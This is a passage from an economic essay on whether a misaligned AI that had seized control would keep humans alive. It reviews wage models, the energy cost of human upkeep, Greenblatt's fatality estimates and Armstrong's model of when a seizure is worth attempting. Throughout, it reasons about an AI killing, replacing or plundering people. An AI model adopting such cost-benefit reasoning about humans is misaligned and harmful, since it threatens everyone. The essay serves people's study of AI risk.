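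While machines are scarce, wages could be high. In the solar panel example, the AI would pay no more than 1 kWh a day because it could always run another machine. Suppose instead that it has plenty of energy but only one machine, cannot build another, and values each checked design at 1 kWh. If the machine spent a day cleaning panels, the AI would lose 100 checked designs, so it would pay a person up to 100 kWh for a day's cleaning, about 40 times what the person's body needs. Econlib's article applies the same reasoning to radiologists. They might keep the parts of their job that need judgement and context, because the computing power needed for those parts would be more useful for reading thousands of other scans.

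So an AI of fixed size could have good reason to pay people well, and neither low wages nor replacement would be a problem. But the same scarcity would give the AI a strong reason to grow. At a wage of 100 kWh a day, a second machine that used 1 kWh a day would save the AI up to 99 kWh a day. The AI would probably have some of its human workers build that machine.

Tabarrok expects growth to help people instead. If humans and AI systems are good at different things, people can specialise, and each additional machine makes their work more productive. Railways did this for horses for most of a century by bringing more traffic to the short routes that only horses could serve, until trucks could serve those routes too.

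## Would human work be worth more than its upkeep?

AGI could do the last jobs that other machines had left to people, just as trucks took over the last routes that railways had left to horses. Several economists have modelled what human work would be worth after that. They usually study wages, but their results also apply to an AI that has taken control. In a competitive market, a wage equals what one more worker adds to total output, and an AI that wanted to maximize output would value the worker at the same amount. However, most of these models take the number of people as given. They calculate what a person adds, which is part of Y in the decision rule, but leave out the upkeep, U.

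### The cost of copying a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI systems can do any kind of work with enough computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute keeps growing. For each kind of work, α (alpha) is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 5 for bookkeeping, five units of compute do as much bookkeeping as one unit of human work.

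Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, and it probably includes producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is pleasant to have, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo proves that machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work.

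The proof also shows why a permanent division of labour between AI and people would break down. If AI systems only designed buildings and people only put them up, designs would pile up as compute grew, while the number of builders stayed the same. At some point the economy would gain more by using compute to run building machines than to produce another design. From then on, one more human builder would only free the compute needed to do the same work.

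If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

output = v × (compute + human work measured in compute)

where v is what one unit of compute adds to output. People and machines add to each other here, whereas before AGI they multiplied each other, so that better machines made each worker more productive. If v is $2 and an hour of carpentry saves 10 units of compute, the carpenter earns $20 an hour, whether the economy has a thousand units of compute or a trillion. Wages in supplementary work are lower still, because if they rose to the cost of the compute, machines would take over that work too.

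In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that an AGI would keep humans around because its own time has an opportunity cost. In the paper's model, human work does keep some value, but only as much as the cheapest copy costs. Restrepo observes that if half of all people stopped working in such a world, they "would not be missed".

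AI copies of human mental work are getting cheaper very quickly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its overview *Economic impact of AI* that the cost of a given level of AI performance in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If the cost of a task that an AI does for $100 today fell at the same rate, it would be about $8 next year and 60 cents the year after. The work of a person who could do only that task would be worth no more than that. The fall can't continue forever, and in Restrepo's model α eventually settles at a fixed level, but the model doesn't guarantee that this level will be high enough to pay for a person's food.

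### Wages that rise before they collapse

A worker could become much more valuable before any of this happens. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine needs for each. Machines take over the easy tasks first. Because the economy needs some of every task, this early automation helps workers. Machines do the easy tasks in bulk, and people concentrate on the hard ones that now limit output. But as machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the few that remain. Eventually some have to go back to tasks that machines can do, and a worker then earns only what a machine doing the same task would earn.

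Korinek and Suh calculate that labour stops being scarce once machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is the amount of machinery and L the amount of human labour. With ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, that share is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In their example with these figures, wages rise to nearly seven times their level without automation, then fall by about 85 per cent as the share of tasks that machines can do goes from 83 to 91 per cent.

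More machinery raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast the economy builds machines compared with how fast they learn new tasks. In a simulation where machines master every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines need only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of very hard tasks, and wages recover after about nine years, once the economy has built enough machinery to make human labour scarce again. If the hard tasks never run out and automation is slow enough, wages rise for ever.

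In one more hopeful case, machines also do research, and productivity may grow so fast that wages rise even though a worker is worth no more than a machine. Higher wages would help someone with a job and a home, but they would be less help to a person whom an AI is considering replacing, because the machines that could use the same resources would also become more productive.

### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

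An economy can make more compute, robots and factories, but not more land, minerals or sunlight on Earth. Workers do worse in models that include these limited resources.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) starts from a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land. Doubling all three would double output, but the supply of land is fixed, so each worker and machine has less of it as their numbers grow. If land has a weight of 0.1 in the formula, for example, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital multiplies output by only 10^0.9 ≈ 7.9, and the wage falls by about 21 per cent. A thousandfold increase in both cuts the wage in half. AI systems count as labour in this calculation, so a thousandfold increase in labour is not far-fetched.

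Better technology can make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI. But it can't do so indefinitely. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, only the shortage of land and energy would still affect wages.

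In a purely human economy, wages have a floor. If they fell below the cost of food, people would starve and the shortage of workers would push wages up again. AI workers remove this floor because their numbers can keep growing as long as wages cover an AI's upkeep. If an AI can live on less energy than a person who does the same work, the wage can settle below what the person needs to survive. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

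Korinek and Suh reach a similar result when they add a fixed supply of minerals that accounts for a tenth of output. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do. In the long run a worker earns what it costs to finance an equivalent machine and replace it as it wears out. Their simulations use 4 per cent of the machine's price a year for financing and 10 per cent for replacement, so someone who does the work of a $10,000 machine would earn $1,400 a year.

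Physical limits also slow the machines down. Jones and Tonetti find that capital's productivity at its tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Yet their model predicts that automation will speed up growth only slowly, because production is limited by its weak links. The delay would give people more time, but would not make them more valuable where the weak link is land or energy.

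Restrepo, by contrast, proves that AGI cannot lower workers' total wages if compute and human skill are the only scarce things. Some workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Since workers could feed themselves before AGI, this suggests that human work would still cover its upkeep. But Restrepo acknowledges that if land and energy are also scarce, the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

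Suppose 100 villagers grow 1,000 sacks of grain a year and need 800 to live on. If machines could produce the equivalent of 5,000 sacks on the same land, the villagers could stop farming, rent out the land and be much richer. This is why Restrepo expects combined wages and rents to rise even where wages alone fall. An AI that had taken the land would owe no rent. It would compare the villagers' surplus of 200 sacks with the machines' 5,000, minus whatever the machines used up.

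In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise expect most people to live far better on other income as their wages collapse. This outcome also depends on people keeping their property.

### Why there might always be jobs

The economist Josh Hendrickson thinks most predictions of mass unemployment ignore prices. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026), he argues that a person gets a job if their wage per unit of output is less than the AI's compute cost per unit. If a worker earns $20 an hour and packs 10 boxes in that time, each box costs $2 to pack. An AI that packs boxes for 50 cents each gets the job unless the wage falls below $5 an hour.

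Hendrickson expects wages to fall relative to the cost of compute. As AI improves, businesses want more compute and less labour, so compute becomes more expensive and labour cheaper until people are the better choice for some tasks. Running more AI agents doesn't avoid this, since each new agent also needs compute. The range of tasks can also grow, because a richer economy invents new products and divides old jobs into more specialised ones, and cheap labour gives businesses a reason to find new uses for it.

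This is a good answer to the claim that people would have nothing to do. But in this account people keep their jobs because their wages fall, and Hendrickson recognises that a comparative advantage is little comfort to anyone living at subsistence. How far wages fall depends partly on whether businesses invest in automation or in new tasks for people. A business bases that choice on wages, because its workers buy their own food. An AI that ran everything would have to feed its workers itself, so human labour would be cheap for it only if their upkeep cost little.

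Other optimists rely on evidence about how easily businesses can replace people with machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. *Don't write off human labor yet* explains that if the elasticity is 0.9, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads companies to use 0.9 per cent more machines per worker. When the elasticity is below one, adding machines makes workers more valuable, much as owning more trucks makes drivers more valuable. According to the newsletter article *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, most estimates are well below one.

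These estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people for most tasks. A truck, for example, is a poor substitute for a driver until it can drive itself. In Korinek and Suh's model, the point at which labour stops being scarce depends only on the amount of machinery and the share of tasks it can do, not on the elasticity. So a low elasticity today is a reason to expect good wages for a while, but it is weak evidence about an economy with AGI.

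*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different task that machines cannot take over: verifying what AI systems produce. It argues that the cost of having people do this will be the limit on growth. Without enough checking, the economy would fill up with work that only looks useful. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI to serve human purposes. But a misaligned AI would check results against its own purposes, and people would have no special insight into those.

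### Work that people value because a person does it

Audiences might not accept a machine as a musician even if it could do everything a musician does. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one suggestion for what will stay scarce is the "relational sector", where customers pay partly for human contact. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society might reserve for people even though machines could do it, such as that of priests and judges. In their model, wages keep growing after full automation becomes possible if there are enough of these jobs.

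Economists disagree about how large this demand would be. Restrepo suspects that machines could make up for the missing human touch by being far better at the job. Few parents would refuse a superhuman medical AI for a sick child because it lacked warmth. Korinek and Suh add that a robot priest could learn to be slightly imperfect, so that nobody noticed it was a robot. According to The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), Trammell has also argued that AI will create new kinds of entertainment, such as fully immersive concerts without human performers. People might prefer a human violinist to a robot one but still spend their time and money on this new entertainment instead.

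Even a large demand for human work would matter little to an AI that did not share the preference for it. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, would have no reason to care whether a human or a machine played the violin. *Don't write off human labor yet* finds signs in labour data of a growing demand for people who specify what they want, and suggests this could last "provided humans still direct what gets produced". Humans would no longer do so after an AI takeover. A summary of a talk by Korinek, *The economics of transformative AI*, points out that an economy can also manage without human customers and could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

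An AI also could not easily support itself by taxing the work that people do for each other. If two people each pay the other $100 for a massage, measured output rises by $200, but the AI has no more steel than before. It would gain only from taxing people's production of things it could use. An economy of therapists, priests and violinists might be large and flourishing by human standards but provide almost nothing of value to the AI feeding them.

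There are exceptions. A company's AI that still has to win over human customers would pay people to represent it, for as long as those customers have money. An AI whose goals happened to involve people might also pay for human work, but only if nothing except real people could satisfy those goals.

### One person's food as electricity

The models do not determine whether a person or a machine makes better use of the same physical resources. One rough comparison uses sunlight, which can feed a person through crops or power a machine through solar panels.

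A human body runs on about 100 watts. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre and crops turn 1 per cent of it into food, each square metre provides 2 watts, so feeding one person takes 50 square metres. Solar panels that convert 20 per cent of the same light would produce 40 watts per square metre, or 2 kilowatts from the same plot, which would give machines 20 times as much energy as the person.

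The 100 watts is about right for an adult who eats 2,000 calories a day. An average of 200 watts per square metre is realistic for a fairly sunny place. In a region with half as much sun, the person would need a plot twice as big, and panels on it would still produce 2 kilowatts. But the 1 per cent is generous. A very good maize harvest of 10 tonnes per hectare stores only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the year's sunlight in the grain, and an ordinary wheat harvest of 3.5 tonnes stores less than a tenth of 1 per cent.

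The table's last column shows how much electricity the plot could supply for each hour a person works, assuming a 40-hour week. If machines could do an hour of that person's work with less electricity, they would make better use of the land.

| Source of food | Land per person | Solar power from that land | Electricity per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops that capture 1% of sunlight | 50 m² | 2 kW | 8.4 kWh |
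| Maize at 10 tonnes per hectare | 210 m² | 8.4 kW | 35 kWh |
| Wheat at 3.5 tonnes per hectare | 640 m² | 26 kW | 110 kWh |

Real solar farms have gaps between the panels and lose some energy in storage, so halving the figures for electricity would be fairer. On the other hand, the table covers only a meatless diet for the worker and leaves out heating, children and retirement.

Machines should easily outcompete people at manual work once they can do it at all. A humanoid robot uses perhaps half a kilowatt. If it took four hours to do a job that takes a person one hour, it would use about 2 kilowatt-hours, plus the energy for the computer that controls it.

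Mental work is harder to judge. Two kilowatts would run about two H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and each does around 10^15 operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. By that measure, even the 50 square metres would support more thinking as a farm than as a data centre full of H100s, although newer chips do more with the same energy.

But an AI doesn't have to copy a brain operation by operation. The world's AI chips could perform about 10^22 operations a second in 2025, which at 10^16 per brain would be enough for only a million people. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most capable AI agents at once, or billions of simpler ones. Growth in the number of chips between 2025 and 2027 explains some of this gap, but probably not most of it, so AI agents seem to need far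 less computation than the brain estimates imply. They don't match people at every job, but for many kinds of office work, 8.4 kilowatt-hours already looks like a lot of electricity for an hour's output.

On energy alone, then, most people would probably be worth less to an AI than machines that could do their jobs. This assumes that the AI has enough solar panels, chips and robots to use the land it takes. Until it does, removing a farmer would just leave the farmer's land unused.

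### While machines still need human hands

AI today depends on people for nearly everything physical. Crews repair power lines, replace transformers and overhaul power stations. Technicians install and service the machines in chip factories, which also rely on thousands of suppliers of chemicals and parts. Some mines use self-driving trucks, but mechanics maintain them. Data centres need people to replace failed parts. These workers in turn depend on others for food, transport and medical care. A single data centre with solar panels, batteries and a store of spare parts might last for years without people, but it could not expand, and eventually it would run out of spares.

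Physical work may hold out longest because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often very hard for computers, while arithmetic is easy for computers and hard for people. A short paper, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), gives physical tasks a much higher α than mental ones. People can then keep doing essential physical work for a long time while the economy grows. They do it permanently only if no amount of compute could replace them or if the supply of compute stops growing.

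Recent results suggest that robots are catching up. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable yet. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. The trial was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose the number of attempts or the robot's speed (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). On other tasks, the model closed a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52 per cent, according to the technology outlet 智东西 (2026). The earlier model had never succeeded at either.

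General-purpose language models can now also control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which they steer a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The models practise each task five times, then attempt it in unfamiliar rooms. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' finding that OpenAI's Astra handled objects better than the best models built specifically for robots.

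All this is still far from what self-sufficiency would require, because maintenance involves long chains of steps. If a repair takes 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 96 per cent of the time, it completes only 44 per cent of repairs. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would complete 98 per cent. Robots can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, which helps, but in a world without people, nobody could help if one jammed a turbine. Language models also misread their surroundings. In simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, one of Anthropic's smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 runs out of 100. The researchers had designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this isn't a typical error rate.

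Robots' abilities are still limited but are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. Over the year to August 2026, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent. In the next three months it rose to 43 per cent, and general-purpose language models took the top two places. Playground, whose business is testing robots, calculates that if this pace continued, the best system would within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. The robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

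Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and forecasts about robotics have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Predicting when AI might become self-sufficient is even harder, because that depends on the whole industrial system, not only on what one robot can do in a test.

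The number of robots matters too. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year. If factories made one humanoid robot in place of each vehicle, they would need about 11 years to make a billion. A humanoid contains far less material than a car, so factories might make several in place of each vehicle. At ten per vehicle, they would need little more than a year. An AI could also manage with far fewer than a billion robots, since much of today's physical work is feeding, housing and looking after people. A reasonable guess is that an AI would become self-sufficient some years after the first robots that could do most manual jobs, and the delay could be short if people had already built the factories.

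An AI that understood all this would not kill its electricians while it still needed them. It might pay them extremely well, but it would also have reason to automate their jobs, since people could strike, make mistakes or refuse tasks. Companies are already spending heavily on robots for commercial reasons, so the AI would not have to start the process.

The value of the last human workers could also disappear suddenly. Restrepo compares two ways of reaching AGI. If compute is scarce, machines take over gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate some tasks, machines take over each task as soon as somebody works out how. In the second case, workers whose jobs can't yet be automated earn a large premium, then lose it all at once when machines can do the last task that uses their skill. If robots learned to repair power lines in 2040, a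 line worker might be worth far more than a robot's running cost to an AI in 2039, and no more than that cost in 2041.

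## What keeping humans alive would cost an expanding AI

A line worker who is worth no more than a robot might still survive if the AI gave up almost nothing by keeping the worker alive. Solar panels on the land that feeds one person could power many machines, but an AI that could spread through the solar system, and perhaps to other galaxies, would have plenty of room for machines elsewhere. Several writers have tried to estimate what share of such an AI's resources humanity would use. They mostly agree that it would be tiny, but disagree about whether that would save anyone.

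### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the 150 million kilometres to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is that distance. Earth has a radius r of about 6,370 kilometres and blocks a disc of light with an area of πr². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = 6,370² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

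or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, would lose that much of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth.

People could live on much less. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky puts the power needed to run every human body at 800 gigawatts, which is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take more. If each of eight billion people lived on 210 square metres of good maize, the fields would need a little under a trillionth of the Sun's light.

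Even if an AI left a gap in its collectors for sunlight to reach Earth, heat from the collectors might make the planet uninhabitable. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that life on Earth could survive a sphere of ordinary solar panels only if the sphere lay outside Earth's orbit, and even then the planet would get warmer. A partial sphere at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun could capture 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. To capture the other 96 per cent, an AI would have to shade or cool the planet. This would take more resources, but shades around one planet would be millions of times smaller than a structure around the Sun.

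### What a month's delay costs

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the AI would lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. He estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that sparing people would delay the AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

Heat is one reason keeping humans alive would slow an expanding AI down. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts of power. If an AI's industry started at that level and doubled every year, after ten years it would release about a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the extra heat would warm Earth by about 6°C. Three more doublings would warm it by about 40°C. To keep people alive outdoors, the AI would have to slow its growth on Earth or move its factories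 into space earlier than it otherwise would.

Even an AI that could last for billions of years would lose something by waiting a month, because the universe is expanding at an increasing rate and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a civilisation setting out now at close to the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that each year of delay puts about three of them out of reach.

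| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |

Greenblatt estimates that sparing humanity would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually have, which fits these figures. Christiano, in his reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. By Ord's figures, that range corresponds to delays of between two days and five years. Christiano himself guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, though he thinks people who expect a much faster takeoff should say hours or days.

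The loss would be about the same for an AI that never left the solar system. The Sun should shine for roughly another five billion years, or 60 billion months, so an AI that waited a month would again lose one part in 60 billion. An impatient AI would count the loss as much larger.

An AI with a rival would too. Suppose two AIs start level and each doubles its factories every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half as many factories as the other, so its share of the total falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of everything, ten billion times what an AI with no competitor would lose by pausing for a month. Greenblatt therefore counts an industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate as one case where a slight reason to spare people would not be enough. The AIs could avoid the loss by all agreeing to pause, but each would have to trust the others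 to keep the agreement.

### The risk from people

The AI could easily lose more from the risk that people would fight back or build a rival AI than from the delay. If leaving humanity alive gave the AI a one in a million chance of losing everything, its expected loss would be a millionth of its future, the same as from waiting 5,000 years.

But Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. That seems plausible once the AI controls the factories. People need advanced chips and a lot of electricity to build a superintelligence, so an AI that took these away would remove most of the danger without killing anyone.

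During a takeover, the AI would not yet have that control. If killing most people raised its chance of winning from 98 to 99 per cent, it would gain a hundredth of everything at stake, which by Ord's figures is worth a delay of about 50 million years. That far outweighs the sunlight and time it would save by not keeping people alive. But killing people could also lower its chance of winning, since a massacre might provoke a response that the AI could not survive. Greenblatt adds that an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. Either way, a weak AI's decision would depend on what helped it win, much more than on how little it would take to feed people afterwards.

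### Cheaper ways to keep people

An AI with some reason to keep people alive might not keep the Earth as it is. Greenblatt compares three options. Preserving the planet, with its oceans and wildlife, would use the most resources, though he still expects it to take less than a billionth of what the AI has. Keeping people in shelters while industry boils the oceans and destroys everything outside would use less. Scanning people's brains and running them as digital copies would use the least, perhaps about a trillionth of the AI's resources or less.

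A trillionth is equivalent to only about two days of delay. Scanning eight billion brains would almost certainly take longer than that, so the low figure depends on the AI being able to keep expanding while it scans people.

People disagree about whether a copy of a person counts as a survivor. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they agreed to become digital, or would have agreed after thinking it over. Soares says he would not consider humanity spared if the AI replaced people with an "optimized" imitation of them. This disagreement would not matter to an AI guided by the decision rule. It would choose whichever option gave it what it wanted at the lowest cost, so a very low estimate of the cost of keeping humans may describe an arrangement that few humans would choose.

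### Would an AI pay even a tiny cost?

Yudkowsky argues that humans shouldn't count on an AI to leave Earth alone just because it has a whole solar system to use. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but the stranger shouldn't rely on him to do it.

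One reader objected to the example by pointing out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. Another said that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky had made the narrower point that, although Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", his wealth does not make him want to. If he spent $77 on every possible purpose, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion, and there are far more than that.

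Christiano starts from the same small number and reaches the opposite conclusion, that a very slight preference either way would decide whether an AI keeps humans alive. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on things most people hardly care about, such as respecting gods they don't believe in.

These two positions are compatible. An AI spares people if its benefit from doing so, b, is greater than what it gives up, c. Yudkowsky describes an AI for which b is zero, so it would not spare them even if c were a trillionth of its resources. Christiano describes an AI for which b is small but positive, so it would spare them if c were low enough. The size of the solar system makes c a smaller fraction of the AI's resources, but calculations about sunlight can't show whether b is exactly zero.

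The AI's choice also depends on whether it thinks in fractions or in totals. A person who gives a thousandth of any income to charity will give more after getting rich. An AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible would instead compare how many it could make with and without keeping people alive, and a small fraction of an enormous total is still a great many paperclips. A month's delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, that is 25 billion stars, or roughly three for every person alive.

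No amount of mining or bookkeeping on one planet could be worth three stars per worker, so ordinary labour would not make up for a month's delay. An idea might, because the AI could use it everywhere. A human idea that made everything the AI built one part in 60 billion more productive would make up for the month, provided the AI's machines would never have found it themselves. That is a very small contribution for a whole species, but a few thousand people might be enough to make it.

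An AI with no use for people might still gain from keeping them alive if somebody else rewarded it for doing so. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store records of human minds and sell them to aliens. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a message into space that asks aliens to treat an AI better if it treated its creators well. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) suggests that civilisations which succeed in building safe AI could run convincing simulations of worlds like ours, and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that spares its humans. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would risk one planet to gain ten by sparing people, so it should spare them if it thought the chance of being in a simulation was above one in eleven. Soares doubts that there would be enough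 successful civilisations to make the offer credible, or that they would choose to use their resources this way. The reward may also be too small. Ten planets would compensate an AI for losing the Earth but not for losing a quarter of a galaxy, although a civilisation that owned billions of galaxies could offer more.

Finally, the AI might have a non-economic reason to keep people alive. It might care about them a little for their own sake, perhaps because it learned from so much human writing. Greenblatt and Christiano both take this seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that slight concern would probably take a form people would not like. An AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" might first edit the people, or might count every animal as a person and build a paradise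 for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. This is a good reason to doubt that slight concern would produce a flourishing civilisation, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, since some of the futures they imagine contain living humans.

### Greenblatt's estimates

If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about 50 per cent of the people then alive to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. By extinction he means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. The 25 per cent is the sum of three parts.

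| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that it kills a large share of people |
| An AI that wants people dead, or wants to change them beyond recognition | 4% | A further 4% chance that it kills many people |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About a quarter of people, on average, if expansion does not cause extinction |

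In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, in which humanity survives, he expects these causes together to kill about 35 per cent of people. That adds about 26 percentage points to the roughly 25 from extinction, for a total of about 50.

Greenblatt's estimate of the risk from industrial expansion depends mostly on the AI's motives. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because it cared or because somebody would pay it. He also sees a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or racing a rival. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68 per cent chance, or roughly 70, that people survive the expansion for this reason. He raises that a little because the AI might have a strong reason to keep people alive, or might not want to expand quickly. This leaves about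 a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, and in more than half of those cases it kills everyone.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds, and Greenblatt calls his own post low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which guess matters most. One reader who accepted most of the reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, counting the prospect of payment by aliens. If 15 per cent replaces 85 and everything else stays the same, including the estimated cost of keeping humans alive, the chance that people survive the expansion for this reason falls to about 12 per cent.

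Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably choose an even lower number. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that the AI kills everyone, and treat the ways people might survive as niche scenarios. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if an AI with effectively all power did not care about people and nobody outside gave it a reason to keep them. His 25 per cent therefore does not apply to Thompson's paperclip-maker, unless that AI found people useful or expected something in return for sparing them.

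His estimate for the takeover itself has drawn a different objection. John Clark Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks people are unlikely to die passively as a by-product of industry, because they would fight back long before the oceans boiled. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and thinks outcomes in between are much less likely. If he is right, an average of 50 per cent dead describes an unlikely outcome.

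## How patience and time horizons change the calculation

Patience could make an AI either safer or more dangerous for people. A patient AI would lose very little by waiting a month for humanity's sake, and Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to tax people instead of plundering them. But the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong comes close to the opposite conclusion in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. An AI with a long future has more time to use whatever it seizes, so it might attempt a seizure even if the odds of success were very poor.

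### A longer future and worse odds

Armstrong gives the example of a person who uses 10,000 joules to make a cat video that an AI could make with only 20. If the person makes 100 videos a day, the AI could make 50,000 with the same energy. Armstrong says the AI would try to take the energy even if it had a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding and the universe were going to last only a day. If the universe were going to last longer, the AI would accept even worse odds.

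One chance in 50,000 of gaining 50,000 videos is worth one video, so the figure is right only if the AI risks about one video by trying. It would probably risk more. Each trade with the person saves the AI 10 joules, enough for half a video, so 100 trades a day are worth 50 videos. Suppose that fighting uses up energy worth 5,000 videos, and that a failed attempt ends the trade for good. With n days left, an attempt with a chance p of success is worthwhile if

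50,000np − 5,000 ≥ 50n, or p ≥ 0.001 + 0.1/n

| Days left | Lowest chance of success worth trying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.2% |
| No end | 0.1% |

Armstrong is right that a longer future makes worse odds acceptable, because it spreads the one-time losses from fighting over more days. But a longer future also makes the trade worth more, so the AI still needs some minimum chance of winning. That minimum is much higher for an AI with a lot to lose. If the AI already had as much energy as the person and would lose all of it in a defeat, it would need at least an even chance of winning, however long the future was.

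Countries rarely reason this way about each other, and Armstrong offers several explanations. Hardly any country is better than its neighbours at everything. Most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader needs time and effort to win over or rebuild. Wars also damage the attacker. The United States might gain over ten million years by invading everybody, but governments don't plan that far ahead. A single AI might, so the restraint of human rulers is weaker evidence about how an AI would act than it seems.

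### Adding replacement to Thompson's model

Thompson and Armstrong reach different conclusions because they assume different things about what happens after a seizure. Thompson's AI loses most of its future income by robbing people, since nobody else produces the zinc. Armstrong's AI loses almost nothing, since it uses the energy better than people did. A small extension of Thompson's model, which does not appear in Thompson's paper, covers both cases. It keeps Thompson's three payoffs, where S is the first haul from plunder, s is what plunder brings in each later period, and T is the tax in every period. It adds two more:

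- K is the one-off cost of conflict and of converting what people owned to machine use.
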